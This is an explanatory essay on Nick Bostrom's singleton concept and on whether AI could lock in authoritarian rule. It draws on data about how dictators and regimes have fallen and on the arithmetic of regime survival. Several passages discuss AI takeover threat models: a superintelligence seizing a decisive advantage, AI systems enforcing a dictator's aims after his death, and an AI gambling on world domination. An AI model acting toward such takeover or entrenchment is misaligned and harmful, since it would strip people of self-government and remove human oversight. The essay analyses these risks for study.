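# Bostrom's singleton, and whether AI could make authoritarian rule permanent

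## Authoritarian regimes and what has ended them

An authoritarian regime is a government whose rulers the public cannot remove through free and fair elections. Most people who have lived in settled communities have lived under one, but so far none of these regimes has proved permanent. Some philosophers and researchers think artificial intelligence (AI) could change this. The extreme case would be a dictatorship with no rival on Earth, one form of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. Judging whether AI could make authoritarian rule permanent requires knowing what has ended it in the past, and political scientists have counted those endings in some detail.

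### The basic terms

Political scientists also call authoritarian regimes autocracies or dictatorships. *How Dictatorships Work*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, defines both words by the absence of fair, reasonably competitive elections through which citizens choose the people who make policy. A regime can therefore hold elections and still be authoritarian. Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had regular elections, legal opposition parties and a new president every six years, but for some seventy years the party made sure that it would not lose.

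Mexico's PRI wanted people to vote for it and stay quiet, but a totalitarian regime tries to control its subjects' whole lives and beliefs. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, emptied the cities, abolished money, forced the population to work in the countryside and decided whom people married. They murdered about a quarter of the population, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that lists long-lasting totalitarianism among the world's neglected problems.

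Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues the goals its controller intends, whether those goals are good or bad. An AI can therefore be perfectly aligned with a tyrant, as in a scenario described by 80,000 Hours in which a dictator gives an AI control of the state's weapons and surveillance and has it continue pursuing his goals after his death.

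### How much of the world is autocratic

The most recent broad count comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that draws on the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. V-Dem separates closed autocracies, where citizens have no real vote for their government, from electoral autocracies, where they vote but the contest is not free and fair. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, 35 closed and 57 electoral, against 87 democracies. Some countries are so close to the threshold that measurement error could change their classification, so the true number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105. The number of closed autocracies has risen quickly, from 22 in 2019.

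Autocracies account for a much larger share of the world's people than of its countries. About six billion people, 74 per cent of the world's population, live in autocracies, up from 50 per cent in 2005. That share depends heavily on V-Dem's classification of India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people, as an electoral autocracy. The figures also do not measure totalitarianism, since the 92 autocracies include present-day Mexico, a borderline case, as well as North Korea.

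### How dictators lose office

Dictators rarely fall to popular uprisings, though that is the familiar picture. The political scientist Milan Svolik shows this in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, which describes the fall of the Romanian ruler Nicolae Ceauşescu as an unusual case. In December 1989 Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another city. The crowd of roughly 100,000 turned on him, protests spread across the country, and the army refused to go on using force. Within three days he was under arrest, and a firing squad shot him after a summary trial.

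Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by non-constitutional means. He excluded natural deaths and constitutional exits, such as those through an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. He could clearly establish how 303 of the 316 leaders fell.

| What ended the leader's rule | Leaders | Share of the 303 clear cases |
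|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls the 205 insider removals coups, using the word for any forced removal by someone inside the regime, such as Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Geddes and colleagues use it only for overthrow by the regime's own military, which is closer to ordinary usage and yields fewer cases. The table covers only irregular exits, so it leaves out dictators who died of natural causes in office.

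In Svolik's account, insiders are far more dangerous to dictators than the public is because hardly any dictator controls enough resources to govern alone. He needs allies, such as generals, party bosses or business elites, and has to share power with them. No independent court can enforce the bargain. If he starts to take more than his share, the allies can only threaten to replace him, and they hesitate when they are unsure of success because they may be killed if the rebellion fails. Most dictators remain vulnerable to that threat. A few repeatedly take more power without being overthrown, until their allies are too weak to remove them.

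Svolik calls these few "established autocrats", and they include Saddam Hussein, Muammar Qaddafi and Joseph Stalin. Each escaped the most common way of losing office with nothing more advanced than patronage, informers and police, but none of them ruled permanently. A foreign army brought down Saddam, a popular uprising brought down Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke in old age.

The mix of causes has also shifted over time. An update of Svolik's data to 2012, which appears in SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*, puts the share of autocrats whom revolts unseated at 4 per cent before the end of the Cold War and 12 per cent after it. In 2010–2012, the years of the Arab Spring, it was a quarter. Coups went the other way, from as much as half of all ousters in the 1960s and 1970s to under 10 per cent in the latest years. (These percentages do not line up with the table above, apparently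 because they use a different base and a narrower idea of a coup.)

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that military regimes made up 38 per cent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990, but under 10 per cent by the time they wrote. With fewer juntas there are fewer coups, so the decline in coups does not by itself show that dictators have become better at managing their allies.

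### How regimes end

The fall of a dictator often changes less than people hope. Islamic extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat in 1981 to end Egypt's secular regime, but Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's inner circle, took over, and that circle kept ruling by the same rules. In Iran, the shah's whole regime fell with him in 1979, and a clerical dictatorship replaced it. After Tunisia's ruler, Zine Ben Ali, fled in 2011, members of his own elite helped move the country towards democracy.

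Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, built a data set to keep these outcomes apart. It covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million inhabitants. They define a regime by the basic rules, written or unwritten, that settle which group the leaders come from and who influences policy. On this definition a regime ends in one of three ways:

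- an opponent wins a competitive election and actually takes office;
- a coup, uprising, civil war or invasion replaces the government with one that follows different rules;
- the ruling group itself changes the rules about who can lead or decide policy.

If one general on a ruling council ousts another and the council stays in charge, the leader has changed and the regime has not.

About 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies brought a change of regime. More than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

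How long a regime lasts depends a good deal on its type. Geddes and colleagues report the probability that a regime or its leader falls in a given year (the hazard rate). Military regimes failed at about 13 per cent a year, and their leaders at 16 to 20 per cent. Monarchies failed at about 2 per cent and monarchs at about 5 per cent, although the monarchy figures rest on only nineteen cases, twelve of which collapsed during the period. In dominant-party regimes like the PRI's, as in monarchies, leaders fall at a much higher rate than regimes do. In personalist dictatorships, where one man controls policy and appointments, the two rates are nearly the same because little of the regime exists apart from him.

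The median authoritarian regime lasted 14 years, and the median for military and personalist regimes was eight. Unbroken spells of autocracy last longer, with a median of 23 or 28 years depending on the data set, because one spell can contain several successive regimes. Iran, for example, has been autocratic since 1925 under two regimes with little in common. So a country can remain undemocratic for generations while no ruling group stays in power for long. Anyone who claims that AI could make "authoritarian rule" permanent should therefore specify whether they mean the ruler, the regime or merely the absence of democracy.

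Geddes and colleagues also recorded how each regime fell. Force, whether a coup, an uprising, an insurgency or an invasion, ended more than 80 per cent of the personalist regimes that fell and more than 60 per cent of the dominant-party ones. Military regimes more often negotiated their exit. Part of the explanation may be that leaders who expect exile, prison or death have little reason to negotiate. After losing power, 69 per cent of personalist leaders met one of those fates, compared with 37 per cent of leaders in dominant-party regimes. Fewer than one in five forced collapses led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of the others. As Geddes and colleagues stress, these are raw proportions, and they do not prove that force caused the difference.

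By 2010 only 54 of the 280 regimes were still in power. But every one of the 280 had foreign rivals and depended on human soldiers and officials, so their record cannot be used to predict how long a regime without those constraints would last.

### How long totalitarian regimes have lasted

Nazi Germany lasted 12 years, from Hitler's appointment as chancellor in January 1933 to military defeat in May 1945. Communist rule in Russia lasted 74 years, from the Bolshevik seizure of power in November 1917 to 1991. The Soviet Union itself, founded in December 1922, lasted 69 years. The figure of 79 years that 80,000 Hours gives for Soviet rule is too high. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since the state was founded in September 1948, and has twice passed power from father to son. By autumn 2026 it will have ruled for 78 years, longer than the communists ruled Russia.

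A regime can also stop being totalitarian without falling. The economist Bryan Caplan makes this point in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, a preview of his chapter on the risk of a stable totalitarian world order. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death. In China, Deng Xiaoping let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao Zedong died. The Communist Party stayed in power in both countries, but the system each leader had wanted to preserve did not survive him intact.

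Caplan then asks whether these short lifespans were inherent in totalitarian rule or accidental. If they were inherent, the danger would be limited because any new totalitarian regime would decay as the old ones did, but if they were accidental, a later regime could learn from the failures. Three cases are too few to settle the question, and North Korea's survival makes it harder to claim that such regimes always collapse within a lifetime. A better approach is to identify the particular weaknesses that brought regimes down or forced them to change, and ask whether a ruler with advanced AI would still have each one.

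### Five limits on central control

One weakness is that central planners know too little. Information about what a factory could produce, or what a household would give up to get a pair of shoes, is spread across millions of places, and planners have to set targets without most of it.

False information makes this worse. A dictator needs to know what his subjects want and what his officials are doing, but people who fear him have good reason to mislead him. Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe in *Authoritarian Institutions* that dictators end up in an "informational vacuum" almost as a rule, among subordinates who are loyal and incompetent. Ceauşescu, for example, called the Bucharest rally at which the crowd turned against him.

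Rulers also depend on people who can refuse to obey them. Ceauşescu needed soldiers to disperse the crowd, and most dictators need allies who could remove them. Workers and officials also have some power over a ruler, because a state cannot collect taxes or run railways without them.

Foreign rivals can defeat a regime in war, as the Allies defeated Nazi Germany. They can also put pressure on it in peacetime, because a government that falls far behind its neighbours in technology or wealth becomes vulnerable to them.

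Finally, rulers die, and their successors may want something different. Egorov and Sonin write that a named successor may turn on the ruler, but having no successor unsettles the regime. Well-organised ruling parties have handled this best. Egorov and Sonin's examples are Mexico's PRI from 1930 to 1994 and the Chinese Communist Party from 1976 to 2019, both of which rotated their leaders regularly. But an orderly succession preserves the party better than it preserves the founder's aims. Deng inherited Mao's party and used it to move China towards a market economy.

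## What Bostrom means by a singleton

All the regimes that political scientists have counted shared the world with other states. A singleton would not. Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University from 2005 until it closed in 2024, took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency would have at least two powers:

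- it could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy;
- it could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

"Agency" here can mean a government, a machine, or a whole population that acts towards common goals with nobody in charge. According to the entry for "singleton" on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the condition is that humanity behaves roughly like a coherent agent.

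### How the idea developed

Bostrom first published the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper about catastrophes. He defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be horrible but would not count, because humanity could eventually recover.

Two of the catastrophes in the paper are lasting world regimes. In one, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world, uses advanced surveillance or mind control to prevent insurrection, and permanently stops technological progress. In the other, a "repressive totalitarian global regime", a small group controls the first superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field, and chooses its goals. If the superintelligence is powerful enough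 to take over, the future reflects only the group's values. Bostrom thought permanently halted progress was much less likely than sudden extinction, but he gave substantial probability to the set of scenarios that includes the second regime. He uses "totalitarian" more loosely than usual, for a regime that is intolerant and stable but need not control what everyone believes.

Bostrom introduced the word "singleton" in an appendix, to name a remedy for a different danger, and did not apply it to either regime. Minds that run on computers could copy themselves almost instantly, so they could evolve very fast. Those that spent some of their resources on play, or on anything else that brought no competitive return, would lose ground to those that did not, and might die out. A society could protect them, for example by taxing the others, but it would then fall behind any society that didn't. Bostrom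 concluded that the protection might work only if there were a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, an arrangement he called a singleton.

Bostrom's 2005 note, which appeared in a philosophy journal the following year, treated the concept separately from this argument about evolution. It described a singleton as a general type of world order that could be good, bad or neutral.

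His 2014 book *Superintelligence* shortens the definition to a world order with only one effective agency at the highest level of decision-making. It also describes how the first superintelligence might form a singleton after gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology or other resources large enough to dominate the world. The holder of such an advantage still has rivals and may choose not to use its lead against them, whereas a singleton has none.

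Since 2024 Bostrom has written mainly on related subjects. His homepage lists *Deep Utopia*, a book about what people would live for once technology had solved humanity's deepest problems, and "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host", a paper on whether the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host" could create norms that matter for AI development. Longterm Wiki, which reproduces material from the homepage, also lists a working paper on open global investment as a way of governing AGI. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes another working paper, "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence", as a mathematical case for cautious acceleration and a marked change from the precautionary tone of his 2014 book. None of these works is explicitly about the singleton, so the 2005 note is still the best guide to what he means by it.

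### Bostrom's own examples

A democratic world republic and a world dictatorship could both be singletons, so a singleton need not be authoritarian. Its policies need not be fixed either. In the republic, voters could replace one government after another, and the republic itself would remain the only agency at the top. Whether a singleton's policies could become locked in is a separate question. Bostrom's definition also doesn't specify how many people rule or whether they rule for the common good, the two criteria Aristotle used to classify governments. Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* draws on Aristotle to examine Bostrom's scenario.

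A superintelligent machine would be a singleton if nobody could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. So would a human mind copied into a computer, if it then enhanced itself and took over the world. Bostrom warns against picturing such a ruler as a huge, rigid bureaucracy. A machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise leave people alone, so that they hardly noticed it in daily life. It would still be a singleton because of the power it held in reserve. It might even promote diversity among people if that served its goals.

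A machine like this could be only so unobtrusive, because to stop a rival from arising it would have to know when somebody was building one. It might therefore combine very light rule with very extensive surveillance. It might also not try to rule people at all. Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues note in *Singleton*, a LessWrong entry, that a singleton could destroy civilisation on coming to power.

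Bostrom's remaining examples involve no government. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values or goals, and the values together with everyone who holds them count as the "agency". This works only for values that let people cooperate, such as wanting to end disease. If everybody wants to be the richest person alive, their shared value puts them in conflict. Even people with the same goal can disagree about how to reach it. It is also unclear how a singleton of this kind would prevent threats, since agreement alone provides no way to stop a group that later changes its mind.

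The other example is a self-enforcing moral code, and Bostrom does explain how this one would be enforced. Followers of the code must treat one another better than they treat outsiders, perhaps by offering better terms of trade. Once the code has enough followers, and they can monitor and enforce compliance, outsiders gain by adopting it whether or not they believe in it, so it could spread to everyone. Bostrom adds that the code must prescribe enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, so a rule against theft would not be enough even if everybody obeyed it.

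### Harder cases

Bostrom counts the League of Nations and the United Nations as the two most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government. The United Nations is still far from being a singleton, because about two hundred separate states make the highest-level decisions. It cannot tax the world's people, its member states choose whether to supply it with troops, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto the use of force against itself.

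A hegemon, a state much stronger than any other, is not a singleton if it has nuclear-armed rivals. It can deter them from attacking, but they still decide whether to attack, and a reckless government or a false alarm could still lead to the hegemon's destruction.

The United States had no nuclear-armed rival between 1945 and 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* presents that monopoly as an opportunity to create a singleton, but the opportunity may have been smaller than it looks. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) is an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage. One participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly building more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and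 1942, and that American bombers would have had to get past strong air defences. KatjaGrace added that even an American victory would not easily have put a small group of Americans in control of the world. The Soviet Union stayed independent throughout those years, so the world order had more than one agency at the top.

According to Bostrom, a government of Earth is not a singleton if there are independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach of Earth. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once, provided they were too far apart to affect one another. A world government could therefore stop being a singleton without any change on Earth, if a settlement on Mars became independent and strong enough to resist it. That possibility would give the government a reason to control who leaves the planet and what they take with them.

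A treaty body that controls only AI chips is the most difficult case. If nobody in the world could make or use an advanced chip without its permission, it would be supreme in its own field. But it would not be a singleton on the 2005 definition, because it could not levy taxes or draw borders, and the states that created it could abolish it.

One participant in KatjaGrace's discussion favoured a weaker test, under which an agency that did nothing except hold evolutionary pressures in check would still serve the concept's original purpose. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that he was not sure what such a limited singleton would mean. The stricter reading fits Bostrom's 2005 note better, because he treats the ability to solve global coordination problems as the one essential property of a singleton. The chip authority could prevent an arms race in AI, but it would have no direct power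 over a race in nuclear or biological weapons. If it used the chips to build an AI that no state could resist, however, it could dictate terms on any subject, whatever the treaty allowed.

### Problems a singleton could solve

A coordination problem arises when each party follows its own interest and they all end up worse off than if they had acted together. Bostrom thinks that some such problems may have no solution in a world with many independent powers. The most familiar example is an arms race, in which each state arms because the others do, and all of them bear the cost even if no war follows. A singleton would avoid arms races because it would have no rivals to arm against.

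He also worries about a race to colonise space. The economist Robin Hanson built a model in which, without a singleton, competitors use up the resources of space in the rush to expand. Selection would favour colonists who spent everything on sending out more colonists. This is close to the evolutionary danger that Bostrom described in the 2002 paper and listed again in 2005. A singleton could deliberately change which traits succeed, so that competition did not drive out what people value.

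Christiano rejected this last concern in the 2014 discussion because he disagreed completely with its picture of how the future would go and why it might contain anything of moral value. Another participant quoted an essay in which Christiano expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present. If he is right, much of the original reason for wanting a singleton disappears, although the argument about arms races is unaffected.

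Bostrom's other example is extreme inequality. A single state, elite or individual might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take an enormous share of the world's resources. The winner might then form a singleton. Bostrom argues that a singleton set up beforehand could have distributed the benefits more fairly. He is therefore proposing to protect against a bad singleton by creating a better one first, which would reassure only people who trust those creating it.

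A singleton that can solve a problem may also solve it badly. A world dictator, for example, could end every arms race by disarming everybody except himself. Independent states sometimes solve shared problems without a singleton. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The argument for a singleton is strongest where a state would gain a great deal by cheating and the others could not detect it in time.

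Bostrom nevertheless thinks the potential benefits are very large, because he believes coordination could achieve a great deal even without superhuman intelligence. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of his book's sixth chapter, describes a "wise singleton" that is patient, careful about existential risks, internally coordinated and free of opponents. Such a singleton could eventually take over much of the accessible universe with no more than present human intelligence.

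### What a bad singleton would lack

Bostrom describes several ways in which other societies limit the damage when a state goes bad. A country with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors. Other states may invade it or intervene in its affairs, and some of its people may emigrate. Foreign technology and science may filter in, and the example of more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution.

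East Germany faced several of these pressures at once. So many of its people had left for the West by 1961 that the government built the Berlin Wall to keep the rest in, and for the next 28 years most of them could still watch West German television. A world dictatorship would not need a wall, because its people would have nowhere else to go, and they would have no foreign broadcasts to compare it with.

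This argument concerns pressure from outside, but most of the dictators in Svolik's count fell to insiders. A world dictator would still have generals and party bosses who could turn on him. Outside pressure probably matters more than that count suggests, since a coup or an uprising may follow years of economic failure that became obvious by comparison with other countries. Even without rival states, though, a dictator would need some way to control his allies and subjects to stay in power.

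A good singleton could reduce the danger by maintaining a variety of societies within its borders. People could then move between regions, and one region could copy what worked in another. But this safeguard depends on the central authority's consent, which a singleton that had turned bad could withdraw.

Bostrom also says that a singleton might add layers of bureaucracy, and that trying to create one by force, against opponents with significant powers of their own, could be disastrous. He notes that trying to prevent a singleton could sometimes have drawbacks and risks too.

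### The singleton hypothesis

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls it an open question but thinks it is more likely true than not. He gives no date. His estimate covers every type of singleton, including a democratic republic and a shared moral code, so readers can't infer a definite probability of a world dictatorship from it. The word "eventually" also makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, because if no singleton exists in a given century, one could still form later.

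He offers several reasons for believing it, and they do not depend on one another.

People have organised themselves into larger and larger units. They lived first in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now they also have multinational organisations, regional alliances and other international institutions. Bostrom says that extrapolating this trend points to a singleton.

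The trend has sometimes reversed. The colonial empires broke up during the twentieth century, and membership of the United Nations rose from 51 states in 1945 to 193. Many of the newer international bodies also coordinate states without ruling them. The last step, uniting the whole world, would also differ from the earlier ones. Groups often merged because they faced a common enemy or a stronger competitor, and a world about to unite would have neither, unless there was one in space.

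Bostrom thinks that better surveillance (including reliable lie detection), mind control, communication technology and AI might make a singleton easier to create. But he also says that as more of life and the economy moves online, wider use of cryptography may make it harder to form singletons that rely on strong central control. Encryption lets people communicate, organise and trade without the authorities reading their messages, which makes it harder for a ruler to detect and stop a conspiracy.

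Cryptography would not hinder a singleton based on shared values, because such a singleton does not need to read anyone's messages. It also gives only partial protection against a central ruler. Encryption hides the content of a message in transit, but a ruler might still install a camera in the room, take control of the sender's device, or force the sender to reveal the password. Large physical projects are hard to hide with encryption, and rulers could also use it to keep their own plans and commands secret. Encryption makes central control harder, but how much harder depends largely on who controls the devices.

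A single agency might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules), then use that lead to stop everyone else from catching up.

Participants in the 2014 discussion doubted that any project could get so far ahead. One estimate they considered was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano thought even this was too low, because it would give the team the equivalent of ten trillion dollars, still only a modest fraction of the world's output. A 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments were more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with stealing theirs.

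The required multiple depends on where a project starts. A team with a hundred times the budget would need a hundredth of the improvement. Another participant pointed out that a project would not have to match the whole economy, since superiority over the armed forces of the leading powers might be enough. Christiano accepted an important exception. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent. He did not think this likely, but he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could produce a decisive lead, especially if it surprised most of the world. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how fast the change would happen and how much warning the world would have.

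A leader might also decline to act. Building on Bostrom's point about human risk aversion, one participant argued that a government with an even chance of world domination or destruction would probably not take the gamble. An AI without that aversion might take it.

**Demand for coordination.** People might come to support a singleton if they saw that global problems were getting worse and that nothing less would solve them. Bostrom thinks that a catastrophe, such as a war fought with weapons of mass destruction, could speed this up, as the world wars led to the League and the United Nations. (He later argued that some future technology might be so destructive that only much stronger global governance could contain it.)

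The same history can serve as an objection, because two world wars produced only two weak organisations. After the second war, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed nuclear technology under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused because communist countries were a minority at the United Nations and expected to lose the votes. Both sides had seen what the bomb could do, but they still did not trust each other with control of it. Splice Today's *A Future World Order* (2024) argues that agreement on a future world order is unlikely for similar reasons. Bostrom also acknowledges that "enlightened resistance" may make a singleton less likely to form if it would do more harm than good.

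### Whether any order could prevent every threat

If we take the power to prevent "any threats" literally, there might never be a singleton. A ruler cannot be certain of stopping a weapon that nobody has yet imagined, or of noticing every error in its own defences.

The definition is better treated as a limit that real orders can approach. Bostrom's wording elsewhere supports this, since he says only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", and only if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it "effectively prevent" internal challenges from emerging. On this reading, the less likely an order is to lose its supremacy in any given year, the closer it is to being a singleton. A current lack of opponents is limited evidence that an order is close to being one, because it does not show that the order could prevent opponents from arising later.

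The definition also doesn't specify whose supremacy has to be safe. Suppose the generals of a world dictatorship overthrow the dictator and take his place. If the "agency" was the dictator himself, he failed to prevent an internal threat, so he never fully had the power the definition requires. If the agency was the world state, the singleton still exists and just has new leaders. It would end only if the state broke up, for example in a civil war that left two independent governments. On this second reading, a singleton could last for thousands of years even if coups removed its dictators as often as they removed dictators in the twentieth century.

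## What it would take for a regime to be locked in

Whether a world state that survives repeated coups counts as permanent authoritarian rule depends on what must stay the same, for how long, and with what probability. Researchers discuss these questions as "lock-in", a term they define in several ways.

### Three definitions

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give the most detailed definition of lock-in in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. A feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a particular time if it was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, so that far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability. These probabilities are the ones a hypothetical observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours. This observer knows far more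 than we do but still treats things like the weather as random. Human extinction counts as a lock-in event on this definition, and so does the spread of independent groups through space if it makes global coordination permanently impossible.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord says lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues object that this definition requires us to specify who might make the change and what options they have. Suppose a dictator builds an army of AI systems that want his regime to continue. The systems have the power to end it, but they never will. Change is clearly unlikely in that world, but it is hard to say whether it is possible.

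Riedel used a narrower test in his earlier *Value lock-in notes* (2021), where an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they do not change over time.

The definitions give different results for a federation of free countries whose citizens have debated ethics for centuries and settled on a set of values. The citizens would still change their minds if given a good reason, but after so much debate nobody expects that to happen. These values are locked in under Finnveden and colleagues' definition but not under Ord's, because the citizens could abandon them at the next election. The federation also fails Riedel's test, since it has neither a singleton nor an AGI in charge. Finnveden and colleagues accept as a weakness that their definition does not distinguish a thoughtful society like this one from a society that has rashly made one person's best guess permanent.

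The weakness matters less for authoritarian regimes. If a dictatorship will almost certainly never fall, the people living under it gain little from knowing that it could in principle. A definition based on probability also allows comparison with the historical record. Under this definition, lock-in is an event after which an important feature of the long-term future, open until then, is very unlikely to change.

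Stable totalitarianism is totalitarian rule that lasts for centuries, millennia or longer. Finnveden and colleagues are mostly interested in periods of at least millions of years. A totalitarian regime that lasted 500 years would not be locked in by their standard, even though it would ruin the lives of some twenty generations.

### Lock-in with and without a singleton

A singleton can be open to change, and a world without one can be locked in.

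| | Open to change | Locked in |
|---|---|---|
| **One agency at the top** | A democratic world republic whose voters can change its policies and constitution | A world dictatorship whose AI systems enforce the founder's aims indefinitely |
| **Several independent powers** | The present world | Several entrenched autocracies, none able to overthrow the others |

George Orwell imagined the bottom-right case in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where three totalitarian superstates fight endless wars that none of them can win. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explains how something similar could come about. He lists sources of change that technology could weaken, such as ageing, the turnover of generations, natural disasters and a government's limited ability to monitor its people. He thinks competition between societies would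 be harder to remove, because a government with complete control at home can still be attacked from outside.

Karnofsky suggests three ways even this competition might end. The first society to develop very advanced AI might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology and take over. The major powers might divide up the galaxy and commit, perhaps enforceably, to leaving one another alone. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. Only a takeover would produce a singleton. In the other two cases, several governments could each lock in whatever they liked within their own borders.

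A singleton would still make lock-in easier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a global government's constitution could last for an extremely long time if AI helped entrench it and the government faced no competition from other states.

The table is a simplification, because a society can lock in some of its features and leave others open. A world republic might make voting permanent and let the voters decide everything else. Finnveden and colleagues describe such a society as stable against everything except certain people's decisions. A dictatorship could have the same structure, with the dictator as the only person whose decisions count. His policies might then change every week without giving his subjects any more chance of removing him.

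### Rulers, regimes, ideologies and values

Whether a regime counts as locked in depends on whether the ruler, the dynasty or the system of government has to last. *Here today, gone tomorrow*, by the statistician John Haywood and two colleagues, examines the succession of emperors in China from 221 BCE to 1911 CE. It reports that half of all reigns ended within about ten years, and that an emperor's risk of losing the throne did not depend on how long he had held it. This implies a risk of nearly 7 per cent a year. The dynasties lasted longer, up to a limit of around 300 years according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). Rule by emperors lasted, with interruptions, for more than two thousand years.

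Locking in a ruler would require keeping that person alive and in charge, or perhaps putting a computer copy of them in charge. Preserving the rules about which group leads and who influences policy is enough to lock in the regime itself. Its ideology, or official doctrine, can change while the regime survives, as happened in China under Deng.

Values are what the people or machines in power actually pursue. They can change even if the doctrine stays the same, because successors can reinterpret the same texts. Finnveden and colleagues define global value lock-in as a situation in which all powerful actors hold values from a much reduced set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. Value lock-in does not require a single ruler, and locking in a ruler would not guarantee it, since he might change his mind. The founder of a totalitarian state who wants his aims to outlive him has the hardest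 task, because he needs both a lasting regime and successors, human or artificial, who share those aims.

### The arithmetic of survival

How long a regime is likely to last depends on its hazard rate *h*, the chance that it falls in a given year. If *h* stays the same, the chance of lasting *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*, because the regime has to survive each year in turn.

A regime with an even chance of lasting 30 years has a hazard of about 2.3 per cent a year, close to what Geddes and colleagues found for monarchies. The table shows how far that hazard would have to fall. The figures illustrate the formula and do not describe any actual regime.

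| Even chance of lasting | Yearly hazard | Cut from 2.3% | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 2.3% | none | 1 in 10 billion |
| 300 years | 0.23% | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 years | 0.07% | 97% | 50% |
| 1 million years | 0.00007% | 99.997% | 99.9% |

An even chance of lasting is a weak standard for something that is supposed to be "very unlikely to change". For a regime to have a 99 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, its chance of ending in any given year would have to be about one in 100,000. For a million years, it would have to be about one in 100 million.

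No government has come near these figures, but Finnveden and colleagues think AGI would make them achievable for what they call a dominant institution, one with uncontested military and economic superiority. They are especially confident about millions of years on Earth, partly because a society willing to give up economic growth and new technology could avoid most sources of change. Their claim is about technical feasibility, and they say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

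### One remaining cause can be enough

A regime faces several dangers at once, and when the yearly chance of each is small, the chances roughly add up. If a regime has a 1 per cent chance each year of falling to a coup, 0.8 per cent of falling through defeat in war and 0.5 per cent of falling to a revolt, its total chance of falling is about 2.3 per cent a year. The dangers that remain therefore limit how much a ruler can gain by removing the others.

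Suppose, for illustration, that our 30-year regime's risk of falling were divided among causes in the same proportions as in Svolik's count of fallen dictators, with 68 per cent coming from insiders and 5 per cent from foreign intervention. Eliminating every removal by insiders would raise its median life to a little over 90 years. Eliminating coups, revolts, assassinations and every other cause except foreign intervention, the rarest on the list, would raise it to less than 600 years, so the regime would still be more likely than not to fall within a millennium.

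Nuclear war is another danger that control at home does not remove. Alfano (2026), in *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, puts the yearly hazard to civilisation from nuclear war at 0.1 to 2 per cent when states keep their weapons on high alert. At a constant 0.1 per cent, the median survival time would be about 700 years; at 2 per cent, it would be 34 years. Alfano calls this a scenario analysis, since the only evidence is one civilisation's eighty years with nuclear weapons, and his range is too wide to support a forecast. But to last a million years, a regime would have to reduce this kind of danger to almost nothing. A singleton might do so by having no nuclear-armed rivals, which is a strong reason to connect singletons with lock-in.

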